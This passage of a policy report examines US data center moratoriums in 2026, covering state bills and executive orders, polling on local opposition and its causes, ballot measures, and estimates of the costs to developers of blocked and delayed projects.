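| Bill by Elizabeth Fiedler, a Democrat | Write parts of the executive order into law | Still a draft in September |

The pause in HB 2533 would end after three years, but the power to prohibit data centers could matter for much longer. Pennsylvania courts generally require each municipality to allow every lawful land use somewhere, so a town that banned data centers outright today would probably lose in court.

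The moratorium had some Republican support. Senator Rosemary Brown of Monroe County backed it, and Representative Jamie Walsh, who also attended the rally, planned to look into large land purchases in Salem Township. Speakers at the rally mostly criticized Governor Shapiro. Colby Wesner, a pediatrician who has used public records requests to uncover data center plans, said the governor had made "best friends" of Amazon and the Data Center Coalition.

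Wesner also dismissed Shapiro's Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards as a "PR stunt". The administration describes them as best practices for data center proposals. Within days of the rally, the House passed HB 2650, which would make the standards law, and sent it to the Senate with two other data center bills, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Three data center bills headed to state Senate* (2026).

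Shapiro went further in August, signing an executive order that makes local approval a condition for state permits, prohibits nondisclosure agreements, and shuts data centers out of the state's fast-track permit program (Aton and Marshall 2026, *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers*). A developer planning a peak load of at least 25 MW must first sign an agreement with the state that describes the project, its power needs, and the company's planned investment. Under the order, utilities should disconnect data centers before other customers in a grid emergency, and data centers should pay the full cost of their electricity service.

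Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro wrote, "I will not allow Pennsylvanians to be bullied by greedy developers." His Republican opponent in the November election, Stacy Garrity, wanted a statewide moratorium. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the industry shared Shapiro's aims, but that the state shouldn't change the rules for companies that had already invested. He added that workers were ready to build. Amazon alone plans to spend at least $20 billion on data centers in the state.

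Aton and Marshall write that the order will effectively halt any new project that local officials oppose. It may have less effect where a plan already meets zoning rules, because officials generally have to approve such a plan even if they oppose it. If they refuse, the developer can sue, and winning would give it the local approval the order requires.

A later governor could also withdraw the order. Fiedler, who chairs the House energy committee, is drafting a bill to write the order and some actions by the state's utility commission into law (Altoona Mirror's *House energy chair drafts data center bill* (2026)).

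None of these bills appears to have become law before the legislature's two-year session ended on November 30, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. Their chances may be better in 2027. *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* (Rizzo, 2026) reports that Democrats who won Republican seats in November plan to make data center rules a priority. The regulation they have promised could mean Shapiro's terms rather than the three-year pause.

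### Maine

Maine nearly adopted the country's first statewide moratorium. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027 and created a council to study how to regulate them. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026.

Governor Janet Mills supported a pause in principle. She said in her office's announcement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned at a former paper mill in Jay. The mill accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023. Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

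Mills said the town had worked on the project for two years and that the project already had several permits. The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, disputed this, saying that town officials had learned of the data center only after she introduced her bill and that some of the permits were for an earlier project at the site. Her committee had asked for proof that the data center would use little water and energy, and she said it never received any.

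On April 29 the Maine House voted 72–65 for the bill, 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). The Senate voted 20–11 to sustain the veto (Kail, *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*). In the House debate, Representative Billy Bob Faulkingham said data centers were important for national security and that the country's enemies wouldn't stop building them.

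Local governments usually avoid this kind of dispute by exempting projects already under way, as Rowan County did. A similar exemption would have saved Maine's moratorium, although Sachs doubted that the Jay project was far enough along to deserve one. On the day of the override vote, Mills issued an executive order creating a 15-member council, which can recommend rules but can't stop a project while it works.

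### New York

In late May, Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, showed no interest in a statewide pause. "This is a local decision for municipalities," she said (French, *New York’s governor doesn’t support statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). On June 4 the legislature passed a statewide moratorium, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Lawmakers had first proposed a three-year pause but settled on one year.

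Hochul didn't sign the bill, but on July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a moratorium on data centers. It covers facilities that use or can use at least 50 MW. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the order requires the state's environmental agency to stop processing discretionary permits for building or expanding these facilities, unless the application was already complete. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares the order with the bill.

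| | The legislature's bill (A11560) | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Pause at 20 MW; some other rules start at 1 or 5 MW | 50 MW |
| Length | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental review |
| Projects it spares | Those under construction when the law takes effect | Those with complete applications before July 14, 2026 |
| Excluded uses | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care | The same |
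| Other terms | Requirements on renewable energy, labor and payments to host communities | Agencies study these subjects and propose terms |
| Status | Passed; still awaiting the governor in early September | In force |

New York's executive order lasts until the state files its final review, so a late review would prolong it. Davis Polk tells clients to treat the delay as indefinite. News reports describe the order as a one-year pause. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), for example, gives the length as up to one year.

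Developers still have several ways to build under the order. Local governments can still issue their own permits, and projects that need only routine state approvals, such as coverage under an existing general permit, can go ahead. Davis Polk also suggests that developers consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 MW, though a data center just under that size could use as much electricity as nearly 40,000 homes.

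Even so, the threshold covers the biggest proposals. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research group in Albany, describes five projects in the state of 180 to 635 MW each. The largest, near Massena, would have 316 diesel generators. Another is a 300 MW campus in Lysander, near Syracuse, where more than 350 residents came to the May 7 meeting at which the town board adopted a six-month moratorium. Local moratoriums still have an effect under the state order, because without one a town would have to keep processing its own part of the application.

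As of May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW of data centers to New York's grid, including more than 8,000 MW requested in 2025. The order directs state agencies to consider making data centers pay for grid improvements in advance and contribute to an insurance pool against stranded investment. It also calls for a guide to help towns negotiate prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labor agreements, terms that construction unions usually seek.

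Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other governors might copy Hochul by issuing an order while they negotiate over legislation. On September 2, the bill was still awaiting her decision (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026). If she signs it, the pause will also cover data centers between 20 and 50 MW.

### Moratorium bills in other states

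By June 8, 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had considered a moratorium, the Rockefeller Institute found. Apart from Maine, New York and Pennsylvania, these were the bills it listed:

| State | Size of data center | How long the pause would last |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Any | To December 2028 |
| Maryland | Any | Until lawmakers pass rules on power supply |
| Michigan | Any | To April 2027 |
| Minnesota | 100 MW | To at least July 2027, until regulators report |
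| New Hampshire | Any | 1 year |
| Oklahoma | 100 MW | To November 2029 |
| South Carolina | 5 MW | Until lawmakers adopt an oversight framework |
| South Dakota | 50 MW | To June 30, 2027 |
| Vermont | 100 MW | To 2030 |
| Virginia | 1 MW | To July 2028, or until utilities have connected all waiting data centers |
| Wisconsin | 100 MW | Until data centers meet certain conditions |

None of these 11 bills had passed by June, and most of the legislatures finish their regular sessions by then. A South Dakota committee set that state's bill aside in February, and Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, opposed any effort to block data centers, States Newsroom reported. New York's is the only statewide moratorium known to have taken effect in 2026.

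Some of the proposed pauses would have lasted much longer than a study requires. Vermont's bill would have required regulators to report by January 2027 but continued the pause until July 2030 to give lawmakers time to write rules. Maryland's bill set no end date. It would have lifted the pause only after lawmakers passed legislation on building data centers together with their own power plants, according to *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026).

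Moratoriums were a small part of what state lawmakers proposed. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026) reports more than 300 data center bills nationwide.

### West Virginia overrides local rules

West Virginia made it easier to build data centers over local objections. Under HB 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey signed in 2025, the state can certify large data centers and the microgrids (small, self-contained power systems) that supply them. Counties and cities can't apply their zoning, noise, lighting or other land use rules to a certified project, so a county moratorium wouldn't stop one.

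The law also puts half of the property tax from these data centers toward lowering the state income tax. The county where the data center stands gets 30 percent, and the rest goes to other counties and two state funds. If a 100 MW campus owed $22.8 million a year, the county would receive about $6.8 million. County boards in West Virginia thus have less control over data centers than North Carolina boards do, and may also get less money from them.

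### Ending tax breaks

A state can also stop subsidizing data centers without banning them. On the day Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium, she announced that she had signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs. By March 2026, lawmakers in several other states were considering ending their own tax breaks for data centers.

Ending a tax break saves public money and avoids most of the legal risks of a moratorium, since a company that was never promised the incentive has little to sue over. It probably wouldn't stop many of the largest projects, because incentives are small compared with hyperscale operators' construction spending. Residents kept awake by cooling fans would also gain nothing from the extra tax unless the government spent some of it on reducing the noise.

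### Federal proposals

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced matching bills in spring 2026 to halt data center projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI regulation. Unlike most local pauses, the bills would use a halt in construction as leverage to get rules for AI itself. Urwin wrote in April that Congress had largely ignored Sanders' push, and neither chamber is known to have voted on the bills since.

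In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up their permits for AI data centers above 100 MW and to offer federal land for them. The order helps developers get federal approvals, but it doesn't change county zoning on private land.

In December 2025, Trump signed another order, aimed at overriding state AI laws. It called for a proposal to Congress that would leave state laws on data center infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms. Even if Congress had adopted such a proposal, states could have kept their data center rules and let counties keep theirs. The Justice Department also supported xAI in the lawsuit over its turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, Our Tupelo reported.

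### Do local pauses just move projects elsewhere?

A one-year local pause gives developers less reason to move to another county or state than critics of these pauses often assume, because starting again takes time too. Developers can find communities that want them, but Rodgers Consulting estimates that rezoning alone takes 12 to 24 months in Maryland. A developer who left for another county could still be waiting for rezoning when the first county reopened.

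The developer would also need power at the new site, and a place in a utility's queue is harder to replace than land. A company that has already spent millions on a site, as ECO TIP West had in Chatham County, North Carolina, also has good reason to wait or go to court.

Moving is much easier for a company that already has a second site. Beltline, for example, won rezonings in both Oklahoma City and neighboring Piedmont in the fall of 2026. If either government had refused, the company could have shifted investment to the other site. Repeated extensions also make leaving more attractive. DeKalb County's 100-day pause would have been worth waiting out, but few developers would wait 20 months without knowing what the rules will be.

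No published study appears to track where blocked projects go. Researchers could compare new applications in counties bordering places with a pause to those in similar counties farther away. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, SemiAnalysis found that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three US projects. If that is right, pauses have given few projects a reason to move. But a count of delays could miss projects that developers canceled, such as those in Apex and Monterey Park, and projects they never applied to build because of a pause.

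A pause can give residents what they wanted even when the project moves elsewhere. If a campus goes up 20 miles away, the first town won't hear its fans or supply its water, though another town may. Electricity costs are harder to avoid, because a project that moves within the PJM region still adds to demand in the same capacity auctions. New York has a separate grid operator, so a developer that leaves New York for Pennsylvania reduces demand on New York's grid and adds to PJM's shortage.

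## Why did the opposition spread so quickly?

In March 2025, 51 percent of American voters supported building data centers in their local area and 26 percent opposed it. By April 2026, about 25 percent supported it and 65 percent opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. Large proposals probably set off most of the early disputes. The opposition then spread, through news coverage and the example of neighboring governments, to places where nobody had proposed a data center. Distrust of AI and technology companies probably made people more willing to object, but it explains the sudden change less well.

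### What the polls measure

Polls from the same month can differ by more than 20 points because their questions differ. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 percent of adults opposed AI data centers in their area, and almost everyone took a side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that only 49 percent opposed new data centers in a survey that ended the same month. That survey's question didn't single out AI, and about 30 percent of people neither supported nor opposed the idea.

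Polls that repeat the same question show the trend better. Annenberg's figure rose from 49 to 61 percent by early summer. Heatmap Pro, a research service, found voters evenly split in August 2025. A year later, 75 percent opposed a data center near their community, TechRadar reported.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Opposed | Party differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | 71% | Democrats 75%, independents 74%, Republicans 63% |
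| Change Research | April | Voters | 65% | Not recorded |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | Democrats 69%, independents 53%, Republicans 54% |
| Heatmap Pro, via TechRadar | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | Opponents lead by 65 points among independents and 43 among Republicans |

Fewer people want a national ban on data centers than object to a data center nearby. In a March survey of 2,187 people, 35 percent supported a national ban, 20 percent opposed one and 45 percent weren't sure (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, 2026).

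### Who organizes the opposition

The number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, and opponents collected nearly as many petition signatures as in the second half of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the count rose from 396 groups to 833, in 49 states. The count doesn't show how many people belong to the groups.

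Most of this organizing is local. In Georgia, about 1,750 people signed a petition against the $17 billion campus in Coweta County, and nearly 900 came to one hearing in Monroe County, Bommarito reports. Socialist groups went door to door in Charlotte and helped run the email campaign in Seattle. Conservative rural residents object to losing farmland, and Republican lawmakers in South Carolina have sponsored a bill to restrict tax breaks for data centers.

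National groups joined later. In December 2025, a coalition of more than 230 organizations, led by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, called for a national moratorium. By June 2026, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP were backing a coalition of 500 groups, and opponents held a nationwide protest on July 18, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

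Some local pauses came before the national campaigns, which suggests that the campaigns did not start the opposition. Peculiar, Missouri, adopted its pause in August 2024, and the Georgia counties and St. Charles acted months before the December campaign. National groups may have sped up the opposition in 2026, when the numbers of groups and pauses both grew quickly. Even then, Spotlight PA (2026) describes the movement as a series of separate fights with different motives. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who backs a data center project in Utah, has claimed that national opponents receive Chinese money, but experts told Rogelberg that there is little evidence for this.

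### More and larger proposals

Governments often paused data centers soon after a developer arrived. In Michigan, for example, the number of pauses grew rapidly over the winter, after developers began considering sites across the Lower Peninsula. Many of the new projects were in rural areas where residents and officials had never dealt with a hyperscale campus. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that this inexperience makes public meetings more heated.

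But proposals are only part of the explanation, because some places adopted pauses without one. Of the 12 early pauses in North Carolina, five were in places with no known project or inquiry. Carver, Minnesota; Hood River, Oregon; and Mason, Michigan, also acted before anyone had applied. Data Center Watch found that in some places "the mere rumor of a data center was enough to trigger organized resistance." A government without a proposal may still need to have heard of one nearby before it adopts a pause.

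State law limits what local governments can do, so the places with the most pauses don't necessarily have the most opposition. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a statewide ban in Texas and Michigan, but counted 12 counties with a ban or pause in Michigan and only one in Texas, where counties generally can't zone land. Virginia has more data centers than almost any other state, but its courts don't allow moratoriums.

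### Neighbors copying one another

Copying can explain why places without a developer acted. Bommarito reports that the community development director in Northville, Michigan, said events in nearby communities had led the city to act early. Bommarito suggests that pauses spread through local news, regional planning bodies, and lawyers and consultants who work for several governments. In Georgia, several counties and cities that acted later cited the same concerns as the earlier ones and chose pauses of similar length.

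Some passages in Hillsborough's ordinance match the one Apex had adopted six weeks earlier. Shared wording is better evidence of copying than a cluster of moratoriums is, because neighboring counties often share the power lines and cheap land that attract developers, so they may act independently.

Copying explains officials' choice of response better than it explains residents' anger. In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings and found 1,707 that discussed data centers. Positive comments led negative ones by almost 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative comments led by about 60 points when members of the public did most of the talking.

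Rauh and colleagues used a language model to classify the comments. The model confused support with opposition in only four of the 67 passages that the researchers had labeled positive or negative by hand. People who speak at meetings are probably angrier than their neighbors, but the gap is consistent with the polls and suggests that residents pushed officials to act.

### Rising power bills

If electricity bills were the main cause, opposition should be strongest where data centers have raised bills most. Ohio, which has the most entries in Bommarito's inventory, belongs to the PJM grid, where data centers have pushed up capacity prices. But the states with the next most entries are Georgia, which is outside PJM, and Michigan, which is mostly outside it. The timing fits better, since PJM's first big price increase took effect in June 2025, while support for local data centers was falling.

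Worry about energy costs only weakly separates opponents of data centers from supporters. Gallup found that 73 percent of people who worry about the availability and cost of energy oppose a local data center, compared with 65 percent of those who don't. The gap is much larger for worry about the environment: 78 percent of people who worry about it are opposed, compared with 52 percent of those who don't.

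A Harvard poll of 1,000 people in November 2025 gave a similar result. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. About half of that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). That result is partly circular, because someone who already dislikes a project will probably say it would make life worse.

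People can also fear higher bills where data centers haven't raised them. According to the blogger Andy Masley, a widely repeated claim of a 267 percent increase came from the wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a closed nuclear plant in New York. Politicians and a news report presented it as an increase in household bills. Masley thinks years of such coverage, some accurate and some not, explain most of the opposition.

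### Secrecy

Secret negotiations clearly made some disputes worse, as in St. Charles. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) give the best estimate of how often opponents raise secrecy. They used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers, then grouped the 243 opposing posts by argument. About 43 percent were mainly about water, power and other resources, and 34 percent were mainly about secrecy and disputed approvals.

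The first figure is probably too high. Koyama and colleagues told the model to count a post as opposition whenever it raised concerns about resources, even if the writer hadn't taken a side. The posts also include some about projects in Canada.

Secrecy is less useful for explaining why some projects met more resistance than others, because it is so common. Most of the Virginia projects that Bonds surveyed had nondisclosure agreements. No published study appears to compare opposition to secret projects with opposition to open ones. In places that no developer had approached, there were no secret talks to object to.

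### Distrust of AI and technology companies

Vila argues that many people now oppose data centers because they oppose AI. "They consider that stopping data centers is the way to stop AI development," he said (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*). Citing a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, Bove reports that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center.

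The 8 percent figure seems to measure how many people know they live near a data center. Pew Research Center found that about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one. Pew also found that living close to one has little effect on people's opinions, so most opponents aren't reacting to a building they can see or hear. They could still be worried about one being built nearby in the future, rather than about AI.

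In an experiment, University of Virginia researchers asked 809 adults how they would feel about a facility within 10 miles of their home, and chose at random whether it was a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. People liked the data center less than the nuclear plant, but more than the landfill. They also rated data center developers as the most likely to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead (Cole 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*).

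Cole concludes that people are judging the AI industry as a whole, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because the four facilities differ in many other ways. People also expected the data center to do the least for their town, which could explain the result even if their views of AI played no part. They liked the warehouse best even though it reminded them of Amazon, so they don't object to everything a technology company builds.

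Opinion about AI itself has changed too little to explain the rise in opposition. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, while the share of people who expect AI to harm the country stayed at about 40 percent. Frequent AI users were more optimistic about its effects on the country, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center as people who never use AI (60 percent versus 64 percent).

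How many opponents mention AI depends on how pollsters ask. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, half mentioned resources and, by Masley's reading, between 14 and 27 percent mentioned AI. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* gave 1,000 people a list of things they might consider, and 44 percent chose job losses from AI or automation, while 59 percent chose energy or water prices. AI is therefore the main motive for some opponents and an additional one for many others. Existing distrust may also have started to matter only when people heard about a project.

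### Ordinary resistance, or a demand for a better deal?

Much of the opposition looks like the resistance that other large projects meet. In April 2026, Change Research found that about 25 percent of voters supported data centers in their local area, but only 17 or 18 percent supported one close to home. Gearino (2026) notes in *Where Opposition to Data Centers and Renewable Energy Projects Converge* that opposition to data centers overlaps with rural opposition to renewable energy. In the Harvard poll, data centers were more popular than petrochemical plants and less popular than car factories and warehouses.

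Neighbors' ordinary resistance to unwanted projects doesn't explain how quickly the opposition spread, however. Rauh and colleagues found that the share of local meetings mentioning data centers rose from under 1 percent in early 2023 to nearly 10 percent in spring 2026. Mentions of casinos and drug treatment clinics, which neighbors also tend to resist, stayed about the same. Opposition to data centers is also higher than the peak of 63 percent that Gallup recorded for opposition to nuclear plants.

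Others see the opposition as a demand for better terms. Third Way, a center-left think tank, finds that Americans will accept data centers only if their communities benefit substantially and don't bear the costs. Cole's results support this, because people were more willing to accept a facility they expected to help their town. Among people who told Gallup they favored a local data center, 55 percent mentioned jobs.

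Better offers sometimes help a developer win a council's vote, as Beltline did in Oklahoma City. But promises of millions of dollars didn't win over Coachella or Ypsilanti Township, which suggests that the opposition isn't only about terms. Developers also can't easily offer jobs, the benefit that supporters mention most, because data centers employ few people once they open.

### The November 2026 elections

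In early April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the year. On November 3 alone, voters in 10 states decided 41 such measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

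Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, some of them only advisory. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 MW. Voters in Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned all data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Places that hold such votes aren't typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where many people already object. In Ohio, though, the results match statewide opinion. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

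Data centers also became an election issue. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", though voters had many other reasons to choose between them. The link is clearer in Festus, Missouri, where half of the city council lost re-election after approving a data center, according to the Bull Moose Project's *A Way Forward on Data Centers*. In Iowa, Zach Lahn promised a moratorium and beat a Trump-backed opponent in the primary for governor.

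## What has local opposition cost the builders?

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. Fortune reports that the group counted 48 projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025. Many of these projects are only delayed, and the dollar figures are developers' planned spending, which is far more than they lost.

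### What the $130 billion includes

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which Fortune (2026) calls an AI security consultancy. 10a Labs does research for AI companies and American technology firms, according to Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy. Data Center Watch publishes short summaries for free and sells the details, charging $2,500 for its report on the second quarter of 2025. It therefore benefits commercially if opposition looks like a serious risk, though that doesn't make its counts wrong.

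The free summary for early 2026 doesn't define a delay or separate delayed projects from blocked ones. Data Center Watch's first report, which covered about two years to early 2025, listed $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, so 28 percent of the value was blocked. If the share were the same in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion would have been blocked.

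Both categories in that first report were broad. Exponent notes that many of the delays came from permitting or changes in regulation. Companies had withdrawn some of the "blocked" projects and then proposed them again nearby. Causes can also overlap. Rogelberg reports that Natelli Investments blamed changes to zoning rules when it withdrew a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, but residents had also protested and petitioned against the project.

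Headlines often described projects as blocked when some were only delayed. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* did this, although the article itself says "blocked or delayed". Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* described the projects as "successfully blocked", and *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) made the same mistake for the second quarter.

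The value of a project is usually the total investment its developer has announced, which may cover several buildings and many years. A developer whose $2 billion proposal fails loses what it has spent so far and can invest the rest elsewhere. One huge announcement can also distort a total. The Utah project that Kevin O'Leary backs is supposed to cost $100 billion, more than the total for all the projects Data Center Watch counted in the second quarter of 2026.

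### Later counts

The value of disrupted projects fell to $68 billion in the second quarter. The 45 projects affected were still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

Local opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to figures from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). The 16 projects were worth $64 billion. Local governments formally denied seven of them and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

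The highest estimate comes from Heatmap Pro, which also sells its research. It counted at least $260 billion worth of projects canceled after sustained local opposition in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it in the third quarter, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Its third-quarter figure is about twice Relae's. Both firms count only cancellations, so they probably found different projects or valued them differently.

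Heatmap Pro considers its total too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. The total also leaves out some projects stalled by state orders, such as the pause on new grid connections that Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered in the summer.

| Count | Period | Projects | Value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, via Exponent | About two years to early 2025 | Not given | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
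| Data Center Watch, via Fortune | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae, via McLaren | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |
| Heatmap Pro, via Heatmap News | January–September 2026 | Not given | $260 billion | Canceled |

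Heatmap Pro also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled. If the same share applied to the value of Data Center Watch's first-quarter projects, about $65 billion of the $130 billion would be blocked for good. A reasonable range for the value blocked for good is therefore $37 billion to $65 billion.

### What a year's delay costs

A delay costs a developer money in several ways:

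- It has to pay landowners to extend its options, which are contracts that let it buy the land later at a set price.
- It pays interest on what it has already spent, or gives up what that money could have earned elsewhere.
- Equipment it has ordered may arrive before there is a building to put it in.
- Its rent or computing income starts later, and a tenant may leave.
- It may lose its place in the utility's queue.

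MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) values 47,000 MW of projects under construction worldwide at about $550 billion, or $11.7 million per megawatt. That figure is low enough that it presumably leaves out most of the servers. At that price, a developer would spend about $2.3 billion to build a 200 MW data center to rent to a cloud company.

In an invented example, a developer expects a profit of 20 percent, or $460 million, and could earn 8 percent a year on its money elsewhere. Before construction, it has spent $40 million on land and put down a 15 percent deposit on $600 million of equipment. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that deposits of 10 to 15 percent are now standard for on-site power systems.

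| Cost of a one-year delay | Before construction | After the building is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | $130 million | $2.3 billion |
| Return lost on that money | $10 million | $184 million |
| Cost of receiving the profit a year late | $37 million | $37 million |
| Lawyers, staff and redesign | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $52 million | $226 million |

The early delay costs about 2 percent of the building's price and the late one about 10 percent, assuming the tenant stays and its lease still runs for the full term. This difference helps explain why residents have more influence before construction, when a developer can still afford to wait or leave.

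Idle servers would cost much more. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per megawatt for the Vineland data center, filling this building with servers would cost another $5.3 billion. If the servers last five years, leaving them unused for a year would waste about $1 billion. But their owner could usually install them in another building, because AI companies are short of computing power.

The worst outcome for a developer could be losing its place in the grid queue. A connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A developer that had to rejoin the queue there would probably give up the site.

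### Why some large projects were late

Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has faced a combination of opposition and other problems. Its developers wanted to power it with two gas plants. They applied for a separate permit for each plant and promised to keep each one's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level that would trigger a stricter review. State regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.

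In March 2026 the state extended its review by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the company's plans to change its application. Oracle withdrew the gas plants in April and proposed fuel cells instead. The fuel cells also need gas, but New Mexico's land office refused to let the only pipeline planned for the site cross state land, and federal regulators began a full review of its route.

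Oracle said on a June earnings call that it still expected to deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect first power in 2029. Residents' comments helped slow the air permits, but most of that two-year difference is due to the pipeline.

DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW at Vineland in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer than expected. Local opposition had little to do with these early delays. Core Scientific, the developer of a campus in Denton, Texas, told investors about permitting problems, a redesign for new AI chips, and bad weather there.

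### What companies say and offer

Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the real estate company JLL, told Fortune that local opposition is "becoming a huge problem." He said he had recently worked on seven or eight deals where opponents went door to door or put up yard signs.

The largest companies have nevertheless kept raising their budgets. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on a February earnings call that the company would spend $200 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Google planned to spend $185 billion, according to CIO Dive.

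Companies also spend money to win consent. Microsoft put $31 million into a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. Other operators make payments in lieu of taxes or fund job training. To get power, Meta has a deal with the utility Entergy to pay the full cost of building and running a dedicated power plant, and Oracle is paying for batteries in Michigan. In the invented example, a one-year delay before construction would cost more than Microsoft's $31 million, so a developer could save money by making a similar offer to avoid the delay.

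Companies make offers like these partly out of self-interest. Paying for a power plant protects other customers from some of the cost, but it also gets the company electricity sooner. The White House pledge that Google, Microsoft and others made in March covers power costs more broadly, although PJM's market monitor doubts they can keep it.

When offers fail, developers often withdraw before a vote. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that a formal refusal gives opponents elsewhere something to cite. After withdrawing, the developer can change its design or look for land that needs fewer approvals. Some projects go ahead despite a refusal. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a local vote against it.

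### How opposition compares with other bottlenecks

In May 2026 Moody's, a credit rating agency, forecast that the six largest American data center spenders would invest $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. The $156 billion of projects disrupted in 2025 equals 20 percent of the 2026 figure, and the $260 billion of cancellations that Heatmap Pro reported equals a third. Both comparisons exaggerate the effect, because the projects would take years to build and the forecast covers one year of spending.

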